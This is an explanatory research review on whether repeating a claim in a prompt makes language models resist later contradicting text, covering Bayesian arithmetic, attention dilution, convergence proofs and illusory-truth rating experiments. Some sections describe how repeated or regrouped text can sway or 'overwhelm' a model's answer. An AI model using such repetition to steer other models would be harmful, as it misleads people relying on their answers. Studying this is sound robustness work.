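# Do repeated statements in a prompt hold a language model's answers against later contradicting evidence?

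## The question and the experiment that would answer it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation, and the question itself. Prompts often contain the same claim several times. A news search can return a dozen reprints of one agency story, and Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles. Later text in the same prompt can contradict a repeated claim. The model's answer may still follow the claim, and it isn't obvious whether the repetition contributes to this.

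A prompt about an invented museum could begin with the sentence "The Tarnmouth Clock Museum opened in 1931" repeated ten times, followed by a passage that dates the opening to 1954 and a question about when the museum opened. If the model answers 1931, the repetition may have outweighed the contradiction. But the model might have given the same answer after a single statement, or it might have produced the most frequent year in the text without connecting it to anything else. One answer to one prompt can't distinguish between these explanations.

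### What a prompt changes in a model

Models process text as tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about four characters of English, so the museum sentence comes to roughly ten tokens. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 of them according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

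$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The model draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "1931" and "1954" were one token each, the difference between their logits at $\tau = 1$ would be the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. This is convenient because the standard theory of evidence also uses odds.

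The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens in 2020, and current flagship Claude models take up to a million, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

Text in the prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly showed that the model could take on new tasks from descriptions and examples in the prompt, with no further training. The prompt can still act much like training while it lasts. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a block of the network with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to the weights of one layer. That equivalent change lasts only as long as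 the context. If someone asks about the Tarnmouth museum in a fresh prompt, the model answers from its training alone, so the ten sentences can affect its answers only within the prompt that contains them.

### The library comparison

Within months of GPT-3's appearance, people were arguing about whether language models believe anything. In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, an August 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, skybrian (2020) suggested that GPT-3 believes either nothing or everything, and that asking what it believes is like asking what a library believes. A library can hold two books that contradict each other because it only stores them. On this view, GPT-3 doesn't use judgement to settle contradictions in its training text. It is consistent where the internet agrees. Where two versions of a poem are equally common, it probably picks one at random. Flat-earth rants differ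 in style from school science books, so the style of the prompt determines whether GPT-3 says the earth is flat or round.

Commenters objected that people are not so different. One wrote that most of us carry contradictory beliefs and never notice. skybrian replied that people often notice when something doesn't fit and then ask about it, but that GPT-3 seemed to have no built-in preference for doing so. Another commenter thought the claim about style was an empirical matter and that nobody should hold strong views on it without testing. A third asked what a test would look like.

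The post was about contradictions in the training data, but its idea extends fairly naturally to the prompt. If the model is like a library, we would expect a prompt with ten sentences for 1931 and one passage for 1954 to produce the more common year, 1931. If the model has beliefs, we would expect its answer to depend on where the ten sentences came from. Betz and Richardson later argued for this second picture in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, claiming that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally on new evidence. Their models were trained on synthetic text designed for the purpose, so the result shows that a language model can work this way, but not that the models in general use do.

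### The reference experiment

The test for the museum case uses a prompt made up of a block of statements $x$ repeated $N$ times, a contradicting passage $c$, and a question $q$. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar notation for prompts that repeat a fixed block word for word $N$ times, but its question comes before the block and no passage contradicts the block.

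Let $P_N$ be the share of runs in which the model answers 1931 after $N$ copies of the sentence and the passage for 1954. Persistence at $N$ is then the difference

$$P_N - P_1$$

Subtracting $P_1$ isolates the effect of repetition. A model that answers 1931 in 90% of runs after one copy and in 92% after ten mostly ignores the contradiction, but repetition adds only two points. If the rate instead rises from 20% to 70%, the contradiction usually changes the answer after one copy but not after ten, and the model's persistence is 50 points.

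The measure can't show much effect from repetition when $P_1$ is already close to 100%. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of them after a single report, so further copies could add at most seven points. The experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing log odds instead of percentages, or by adjusting the contradicting passage until the model follows a single copy about half the time.

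Apart from $N$, four things can move the answer, and the experiment has to vary each of them while holding the rest still.

Increasing $N$ also makes the prompt longer, so ten copies should be compared with one copy plus nine sentences of the same length about other museums. Metales and colleagues included a control of this kind. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 71% of the false claims after three identical reports and only 44% after ten. Acceptance also fell, to 40%, when the three identical reports were mixed with seven on unrelated matters, so the extra text alone could explain the drop. For Microsoft's phi4, the unrelated reports made hardly any difference (90% without them, 93% with them), while ten copies cut acceptance to 50%, although some of its answers to the longer prompts overran the length limit and counted as rejections.

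The experiment also needs a version with the order swapped, so that the passage supporting 1954 comes first and the copies of the 1931 statement follow it. A model may give later text more weight than earlier text with the same content (a recency effect) or less (a primacy effect). A recency effect would work against 1931 in the original order and in its favour in the swapped order, so a result that holds in both orders is less likely to be due to position.

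The contradiction can be a bare sentence giving the other year, a passage that quotes a deed of foundation, or, most strongly, a statement that the building was built in 1950, which rules out 1931. Elaboration alone makes a difference. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that contain a false fact, such as London being the capital of Poland, followed by a question about it. When they replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens on the same theme, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. Setting ten short sentences against one detailed paragraph is therefore a different test from setting them against one more short sentence. The wording of the question must also stay constant, because in one of the 31 models a change of phrasing shifted reliance on memorised facts by 95 percentage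 points.

Training knowledge may make a model more likely to accept either the repeated statements or the contradiction. Using a fictional museum should prevent this, and invented subjects do seem to work: without a report, none of the models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted more than 1% of the claims about invented people. A full experiment would also use real museums, with the true year in the repeated sentences in one version and in the contradiction in the other. It would also ask each question without any statements to find out what the model knows. Fouilhé and colleagues ran that baseline and found that several of the smaller models could not name any of the book authors in the test. Those models almost never gave the true author when the prompt named a false one, but they had no memory of the true author for the false statement to overcome.

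No published experiment appears to run the whole design, but three studies each run part of it. Hu and colleagues raise $N$, and Metales and colleagues vary the number of copies and the length, but neither study includes an opposing passage. Fouilhé and colleagues test up to eight copies of a false statement against what the model learned in training, whereas the reference experiment would test them against later text.

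### What the answer ought to be

Whether persistence is a defect depends on where the repeated statements came from, and a short calculation shows how much their origin matters.

Suppose the museum opened in either 1931 or 1954, with even odds before any reports, and any single report is right 80% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, a rational reader multiplies the odds by a factor for each new piece of evidence. When there are two possible answers, a source that is right with probability $r$ contributes a factor of $r/(1-r)$ (Kawada and Kellis, 2026, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*). Here the factor is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

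Ten independent reports for 1931 each multiply the odds by 4, but ten copies of one report multiply them by 4 only once because, given the first copy, the other nine would read the same whether the report was right or wrong. A contrary report of the same quality then divides the odds by 4.

| What the prompt contains for 1931 | Odds for 1931 | Odds after one report for 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | even |
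| Ten copies of one report | 4 to 1 | even |
| Ten independent reports | $4^{10}$, about 1,050,000 to 1 | $4^9$, about 262,000 to 1 |

A rational reader would give 1931 a probability of 50% after one report and a contradiction. With ten copies of the report, the probability is still 50%, so persistence should be zero. With ten independent reports, it is above 99.999%, so persistence should be almost 50 points. A model that shows 50 points of persistence is therefore making a large error if the reports are copies, but is right if they are independent.

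The result also holds with more than two possible years. If there are fifty candidate years and mistaken reports are spread evenly over the 49 wrong ones, Kawada and Kellis's formula gives each report a factor of 196, because two sources rarely name the same wrong year by chance. The contrary report gets the same factor, so it and the copies still balance.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of the mistake, in which a man doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. A different newspaper that used the same wire report would have given him a little more evidence, and a newspaper with its own reporter more still. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quantifies this range between a copy and an independent report. In its artificial worlds, a source passes on three reports, each right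 65% of the time, with errors correlated to a chosen degree. When the three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and exactly 1 at full correlation.

We can't tell from ten identical sentences in a prompt where on this range they belong. Identical wording suggests copying, but ten clerks filling in the same form would also produce it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) distinguish the number of visible records from the number of sources behind them. They prove that if the same visible text could have come from different sets of sources, no procedure that uses only the text can always identify the right set. The way text is divided into records still affects models' answers. When Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words as four records instead of one, the answer those words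 supported gained between 10 and 33 percentage points across four small open models.

The reference experiment therefore has to state in the prompt where the statements came from, describing them as copies in one version and as separate inquiries in another. Given enough information, the best current models can do the arithmetic. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the reliabilities and correlations, and also tested an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, both models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error that following the rule produces by itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been very close to correct.

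Ordinary prompts don't include reliabilities, and without them, telling a model where reports came from has much less predictable effects. Metales and colleagues added a note to three identical reports saying all three were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted the claims about as often as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, accepted none. When given a table of sources with no instruction, it accepted 1%. But a reader who learns that three reports are really one should accept the claims as often as after a single report, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 64%.

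## What attention does with repeated text

Nothing in the standard design of a language model counts how often a prompt makes a claim. Ten copies of the museum sentence affect the answer through attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a score for every token so far. Softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, turns these scores into weights. The head then outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, that it takes from those tokens:

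$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_t e^{s_t} v_t}{\sum_t e^{s_t}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $v_t$ is its value. The weights add up to 1, so the copies and the contradiction draw on the same fixed total.

### A toy calculation for one head

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ copies of a statement and one contradiction, each treated as a single position. If the contradiction receives 20 times as much attention as one copy, its score is higher by $\ln 20$, or about 3. The copies together then receive $N/(N+20)$ of the attention.

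To connect attention to the answer, suppose also that the head puts the 1931 logit 5 above the 1954 logit when all its attention is on the copies, and 5 below it when all its attention is on the contradiction.

| Copies ($N$) | Copies' share of attention | Logit lead of 1931 over 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −4.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4.8 |

The answer flips at 20 copies, but the lead never passes 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, ten independent reports gave odds of a million to one, and more reports would raise them without limit. The head behaves differently because it averages the copies' values, which are identical, so the average is the same vector however many copies there are. Repetition can only take attention away from other text, so if the prompt contained nothing but copies, this head's output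 would not depend on $N$.

To keep half the attention against $N$ copies, the contradiction needs a score $\ln N$ higher than each copy's, which is a lead of 2.3 for ten copies and 6.9 for a thousand. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that the lead a group of tokens needs to hold a fixed share of attention grows with the logarithm of the context length. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), a finite vocabulary keeps attention scores within fixed limits, so a head can't increase that lead forever, and every token's share must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows.

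"Eventually" can mean after thousands of copies. *Sessa* (2026) shows that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\Delta$, each token's share of the attention in an $n$-token prompt lies between $e^{-\Delta}/n$ and $e^{\Delta}/n$. With $\Delta = 3$, no token in a 10,000-token prompt can receive more than 0.2% of the attention. With $\Delta = 10$, the upper bound only drops below 100% after about 22,000 tokens, or 2,200 copies of the museum sentence. Up to that length, the bound allows a single token of the contradiction to draw more attention than all the copies together.

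Some newer designs avoid the dilution. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that attention doesn't spread out in this way when softmax runs over only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. If a head in the toy example kept 64 positions and the contradiction was one of them, the copies could fill only the other 63, and their share would never exceed 76%, however large $N$ became.

The toy model leaves out most of a real model. A real model's answer depends on many attention heads in many layers, and on the feed-forward blocks between them, which transform each token's vector separately. The copies also differ after the first layer, because each later copy has taken in information from the earlier ones. The contradiction has taken in information from all of them, and a phrase such as "the earlier date is a misprint" could change how later layers use the copies as well as compete with them for attention.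 The toy model also can't explain why Llama 3.2 accepted false claims less often after ten copies than after three, because in the toy model the copies' share of attention can only rise as copies are added.

### How models copy

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) traces to work by Olsson and colleagues in 2022. An induction head gives high scores to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and makes the model more likely to produce them again. If the prompt ends with "The museum opened in", the head puts weight on the tokens that followed "in" earlier. Ten copies of "The museum opened in 1931" provide ten matches for 1931. A contradiction in the same words provides one match for 1954, while a passage about a deed of foundation may provide none. The wording of a contradiction could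 therefore strongly affect how this mechanism responds, however strong the evidence is.

Other early work measured copying through models' output probabilities. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) examined why generated text gets stuck repeating a sentence, and found that each repetition makes the next one more likely. The average probability that a model gives to a sentence's tokens rises almost without interruption as the number of earlier occurrences, $N$, grows. Among Wikipedia sentences split into five groups by initial probability, those that were more likely at the start also reached higher probabilities after repetition.

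*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repetition raises a sentence's probability even when the sentence is implausible. In tests that included Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the probability of repeated sentences made of random tokens rose from near zero to near one. The effect also appeared when the repeated text had only a single token in common, which the paper calls token co-occurrence reinforcement.

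These experiments measure how likely the model is to produce the sentence again. They include no contradiction and no question, so they can't show which year the model would give. A model could produce the museum sentence an eleventh time after reading it ten times and still answer 1954 when asked.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) later found the same reinforcement in models that listen and talk at the same time. The more times the experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often both tested models said it in the next 20 seconds. When one of the models, PersonaPlex, fell into a loop without inserted words, the dominant word was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

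Xu and Fang offer a more general explanation. They show that in a very long context, a head's output approaches a function of only the current token and the input's covariance, which summarises how its features vary together, so the individual earlier tokens no longer matter. Through a stack of layers, the final state approaches one that depends on the current token alone, and text generated from such states falls into loops. On this account, the loops come from attention itself and not just from the method of choosing each next token. But the proof requires the input's statistics to stay the same throughout, which they don't in a prompt that switches from 1931 to 1954.

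### The convergence theorem

Hu and colleagues proved a result about exact copies that holds without this condition. Their prompt has a prefix with the question and any instructions, then a block of $T$ tokens repeated $N$ times, then a short suffix such as "Answer:". In one example, the question is how many months a US senator served before he died, and the repeated block is the sentence "'Five' is true."

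The theorem concerns the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the logits for its answer from that token's final vector. As $N$ grows, the token's vector in every layer approaches a limit, so the answer probabilities also approach limits. The proof has five steps.

First, attention scores stay within fixed limits. The theorem covers models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its vectors through angles proportional to that position. The score between the last token and a token in one of the copies then depends on the distance $\delta$ between them as a finite sum of waves:

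$$s(\delta) = c_0 + \sum_i \left(\alpha_i \cos \omega_i \delta + \beta_i \sin \omega_i \delta\right)$$

Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so the score stays between some $-M$ and $M$ however far back the copy is.

Next, the head's output approaches a limit as the number of copies grows. In the first layer, matching tokens in different copies have identical vectors and differ only in distance. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the attention formula by the prompt length turns each into an average over the copies. A wave's ups and downs cancel in a long average. If the wave advances by an angle $\theta$ at each step, its average over $G$ steps is at most $2/(G\,|1-e^{i\theta}|)$ in size, which shrinks to zero as $G$ grows. But a wave that makes whole turns at each step has a constant value, so its average is constant too. Every term in the denominator is at least $e^{-M}$,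 so the denominator can't shrink to zero and the ratio has a limit.

The third step extends this from one attention head to the whole layer. The layer's remaining operations are continuous, so their outputs converge when their inputs do.

The second layer is harder to analyze because the copies are no longer identical, since each has a different number of copies before it. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the averaging argument to the copies. Late copies have so many others before them that their vectors become nearly the same. Only a fixed number of early copies differ noticeably, and their share of the attention goes to zero as the number of copies grows.

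Finally, the same argument applies at each layer, because nearly periodic input produces nearly periodic output, with errors that can be made as small as needed. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) had used a similar layer-by-layer argument for a single repeated token, where each layer multiplies the error by at most a constant.

The repeated answer's logit minus the original answer's logit therefore has a limit too. If the limit is positive, enough copies will change the answer, but if it is negative, even unlimited repetition leaves the original answer ahead. Hu and colleagues show examples in which the answer flips almost at once, only after many copies, or never.

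The theorem assumes that rotary embeddings are the only source of position information, that the model runs without randomness, that its internal vectors stay within a fixed size, and that the context window is infinite. It sets no upper limit on how many copies it takes for the answer to settle, so only experiments can show whether a real prompt reaches that point.

Hu and colleagues conclude that repetition doesn't act as accumulating evidence, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. Vectors of limited size produce logits of limited size for any prompt, even one with a thousand independent reports. The model's odds therefore couldn't keep growing with such reports, as a perfectly rational reader's would in theory. Their experiments don't compare copies with independent reports at the same $N$, which would be necessary to show that the model treats copies differently from evidence.

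### Testing the theorem

The experiments used six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,000 copies. The main questions were 1,769 from OpenBookQA, 370 from MINTAKA and 191 from SimpleQA. For each model and question set, Hu and colleagues measured the share of layers that had settled at 1,000 copies by comparing the remaining variation in each layer's contribution with the total shift.

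With a tolerance of 0.1, between 87% and 100% of layers had settled. With a tolerance of 0.01, the share ranged from 34% for the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA to 95% for the attention blocks of Falcon3-3B on SimpleQA. In their summary for the ICML conference, Hu and colleagues concluded that most layers have effectively stopped moving at this point. At the stricter tolerance, that is true of every model and question set except Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, where fewer than half the layers had settled.

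They also estimated the limiting logit gap and used its sign to predict whether repetition would change the answer. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over the six models.

| Change that the repeated answer would cause | 500 copies | 750 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one wrong answer to another | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| From right to wrong | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
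| From wrong to right | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

High accuracy is easier to reach here than it would be from the question alone, because the estimate uses the model's internal vectors from a run with the same number of copies. By the end of that run, the experimenter could read off the answer. The estimate is useful for showing which layers push towards which answer, but it doesn't predict which answers are vulnerable before the model is run.

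If the estimate matched the limit of infinitely many copies, it should also become more accurate as copies are added. But for Falcon3-7B, accuracy on changes between wrong answers fell from 96.1% at 500 copies to 86.8% at 1,000, and it also fell for Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B raises the average in the last row: it went from 63.7% at 750 copies to 98.8% at 1,000, where the other five models averaged 79%.

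Hu and colleagues also report F1, which probably treats a change of answer as the positive case and so gives no credit for correctly predicting "no change". F1 and accuracy together show roughly how often answers changed. In the right-to-wrong cases at 500 copies, Falcon3-7B must have changed its answer at least 91% of the time, so a rule that always predicted a change would have come close to the estimate's 93.3% accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B can have changed its answer at most 44% of the time. The models evidently differ a great deal in how often repetition changes their answers, and the average accuracy doesn't show this.

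### A contradiction after the copies

In the reference experiment, the contradiction and the question are both part of the suffix. Hu and colleagues prove their result for any suffix of fixed length but do not discuss suffixes that contradict the repeated text, so what follows is an inference from their proofs.

The proofs divide the text into the repeated block and a fixed number of other tokens, which include everything in the prefix and the suffix. In each layer, the direct contribution of these other tokens to the last token's attention goes to zero as $N$ grows, so a contradiction in the suffix would lose its direct contribution too. The copies could not pass the contradiction on, because they come before it and a token can only attend to what precedes it. Later tokens in the suffix could, but their contributions also go to zero.

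By the same argument, the question also loses its direct influence as the number of copies grows. In the prompts that Hu and colleagues used, the question is in the prefix, where the copies can attend to it. But each late copy follows so many others that its attention to the prefix vanishes too. In the strict limit, the last token's vector seems to depend only on the repeated block and on which token comes last, typically a colon or a quotation mark (the length of the suffix can also matter in special cases). Hu and colleagues call their limits "query-dependent", but according to the proofs, that dependence can come only through the repeated block, which names one of the possible answers, and through the choice of which two answers to compare.

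At 1,000 copies, the question still has other ways to affect the answer. Its tokens can score high enough to keep a substantial share of the attention in some heads. The estimate accounts for such effects by adding the exact contribution of the unrepeated tokens and by using the model's actual vectors at that number of copies, since the question has already affected those vectors.

The prompt must be enormously long before the proof guarantees that this share is small. If attention scores lie between −10 and 10, the bound on the combined share of 100 unrepeated tokens is $100\,e^{20}/n$, which stays above 100% until the prompt has about 48 billion tokens. The share probably falls much faster in practice, since few scores will be at the extremes, but the theorem doesn't establish how much faster.

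We therefore can't predict from the limit that a thousand copies will outweigh a contradiction. If a model still answers the question it was asked, it hasn't reached the limit in which unrepeated text stops mattering, so the contradiction may still matter too. But the question and the contradiction could lose influence at different rates. A contradiction that shares few words with the question might lose its influence before the question does, which would produce persistence. Only an experiment that includes both a question and a contradiction can show whether this happens.

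In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) studied text in an order closer to that of the reference experiment. They call a model "overwhelmed" by an opening text if its output stays the same no matter what text follows, up to a given length and with the final token fixed. If ten museum sentences overwhelmed a model, no contradiction within that length limit could change its next token.

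Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how far the later text could move the output logits. If this limit is less than half the gap between the top two logits, the later text can't change the most likely token. If the limit is larger, the later text may still be unable to change that token, but the algorithm can't prove it. They also prove that if the opening text repeats often enough, the model's output approaches one that doesn't depend on the later text.

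This is the closest existing proof to the museum case, but it applies to a much simpler model, with a single layer and without the usual rule that tokens can attend only to earlier text. Stambler and colleagues consider their bounds too loose to be useful for deeper models. Their tests used opening texts of up to 500 tokens, some of them repeated strings, and the text that followed could vary only in the order of its tokens. Contradicting evidence normally introduces new words, so the tests don't show that a repeated statement can make a model ignore it.

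### Independent examples and identical copies

A different line of research treats the prompt as evidence that does accumulate. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked how a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, here the link from a name to a nationality, and weighs its predictions by how probable each concept is:

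$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

Each new example multiplies the odds of one concept over another by roughly the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that example. After $n$ independent examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average log of that ratio. Xie and colleagues prove that if the concepts differ enough, $r$ converges to a negative value, so the wrong concepts lose weight exponentially fast. In small models they trained on synthetic text, accuracy improved with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

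The proof needs independent examples because varied examples rule out alternative concepts. Ten copies of "Albert Einstein was German" fit the nationality concept, but they fit "always answer German" at least as well. Adding more copies can't distinguish between concepts that explain the sentence equally well.

A Bayesian model could still count the copies as evidence. In the synthetic training text, examples within a document are nearly independent once the concept is fixed, and nothing produces duplicates by copying. A model that had learned this text perfectly would treat ten identical examples as ten observations that happened to agree. To discount them, it would need training text in which identical sentences usually come from copying, as they do on web pages that reprint the same notice. So the Bayesian account is consistent with either counting or discounting the copies, depending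 on what the model learned about copies in training.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the Bayesian idea to ordinary models. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 question-and-answer examples in which the answers matched a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. Its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly around the 50% mark, and then levelled off. In their model, the log odds for a concept $c$ over its alternative $c'$ after examples $x$ are

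$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The last term, the evidence from the examples, grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 100 examples would move the log odds only ten times as far as one example would. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on data left out of the fit.

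This growth has no upper limit, while Hu and colleagues prove that there is a limit for copies. The two results may be compatible, even apart from the difference between examples and copies. Once a model gives the matching answer nearly 100% of the time, a plot of how often it does so looks flat whether or not the log odds are still rising. A good fit up to 128 examples is also weak evidence of what happens at 1,000.

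Direct comparisons suggest that new examples usually help more than copies. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) started with 1,000 tokens of examples and extended the prompt to between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens, either by adding new examples or by repeating the original ones. Where repetition did worse, the model must have been learning from the content of the new examples, not just from the format or the extra length. Based on this comparison, the paper dropped two tasks, one on science questions and one on sorting words, and kept nine.

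Repeating an example sometimes helps. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024) tested this on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images as well as text. Repeating a single example was particularly useful when the model had to attach a name to a kind of object, but it didn't help consistently on other tasks. The paper suggests that repetition strengthens the link between the name and the object, while tasks such as inferring an unknown arithmetic operator need varied examples. Linking a museum to its opening year is closer to the naming task, so repetition plausibly strengthens that link too.

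When new examples keep improving a model's answers, the model may not be combining them as evidence. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that performance kept improving with thousands of examples on many datasets with large label sets. But they concluded that the gains didn't come from the model processing many examples together. A larger set is more likely to contain an example close to the question, and the model could be drawing mainly on that one. Copies can't provide a closer example, so this would explain why they help less, even if the model doesn't recognise them as copies. Ten independent reports that the museum opened in 1931 wouldn't provide one either, since they all give the same fact. So the advantage of varied examples over copies doesn't show that a model would give ten independent reports of a fact more weight than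 ten copies of one report.

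## Repeated claims against what the model learned in training

The simplest way to study repetition is to repeat a claim in the prompt without including a passage that contradicts it. If the claim is about something the model learned in training, such as who directed a famous film, it conflicts only with that knowledge. Some of these experiments ask the model to rate how true the claim is. Others ask a question and check whether the claim changed the answer.

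### One earlier mention

The rating experiments take their design from psychology. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked college students to judge 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements repeated from earlier sessions as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The usual explanation, known as fluency, is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth.

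*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for the effect in text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI has since retired. Each run used two prompts. The first asked the model to rate 32 statements on a six-point scale, each for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. The second listed those ratings and asked the model to rate another set of 32 statements, half of which were already on the list. A thousand people did the same task.

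One earlier mention raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.54 points in the model and 0.26 in people when the earlier rating was for something other than truth. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise significantly in either. Griffin and colleagues included these scales to check whether repetition raises a model's ratings in general, which is called the mere exposure effect.

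When the earlier rating was also for truth, the later truth rating didn't change, again in both the model and people. Judging a statement's truth when they first see it seems to protect people against the effect of repetition. The model may instead have copied its earlier truth rating, which was included in its second prompt, so the similar results may have different causes.

Training knowledge was also weak opposition in this model. Its average truth rating for "Spiders have exactly six legs" was 6.0, or "definitely true".

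### Five feeds with one statement in common

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements from Griffin and colleagues, but repeated each one more often and tested four newer models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They classified 65 of the statements as false, 25 as true and 10 as opinions. Some of the false ones contradict common knowledge, while others are obscure or sound invented ("San Mufin monks use trained parrots to herd sheep"), so some conflict with what the models learned in training much more than others.

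The model plays a social media user. It reads five feeds of four tweets, one feed at a time, and can reshare each tweet, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appears in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appear once each. Then, in the same context window, the model uses a seven-point scale to rate the repeated statement and three statements it hasn't seen. Each statement is the repeated one in ten different sets of feeds, with three runs of each set. The experiment covers the same four attributes and uses two temperatures for every model except GPT-5-nano. It produced 336,000 ratings.

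The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of unseen ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

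Qwen2.5-7B had the largest rise in truth ratings, but Bouleimen and colleagues attribute the rise to mere exposure because the model's importance ratings rose even more. If showing a claim five times raises a model's ratings on every scale, a higher truth rating is weak evidence that the model treats the claim as truer. Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, so the researchers conclude that it has a genuine illusory truth effect.

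The two models are more alike than these labels suggest. All four ratings rose in both, and the truth ratings rose by almost the same amount, so the distinction depends mainly on the importance ratings. The models differed more clearly on the opinions, where Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings did not rise and Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 0.50, but there were only ten opinions.

Gemma-3-4b showed the largest of these effects, but its average truth rating only rose from 3.82 to 4.79, roughly from "uncertain" (4) to "possibly true" (5).

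In the copying experiments, repetition made a sentence's tokens more probable, which is perhaps the closest thing in a model to fluency in people. But if higher token probability were enough to raise truth ratings, we would expect a clear rise in all four models, and ratings clearly rose in only two. GPT-5-nano's ratings did not change, although other kinds of influence evidently affect the same company's larger GPT-5. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a finding by Geng and colleagues that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion.

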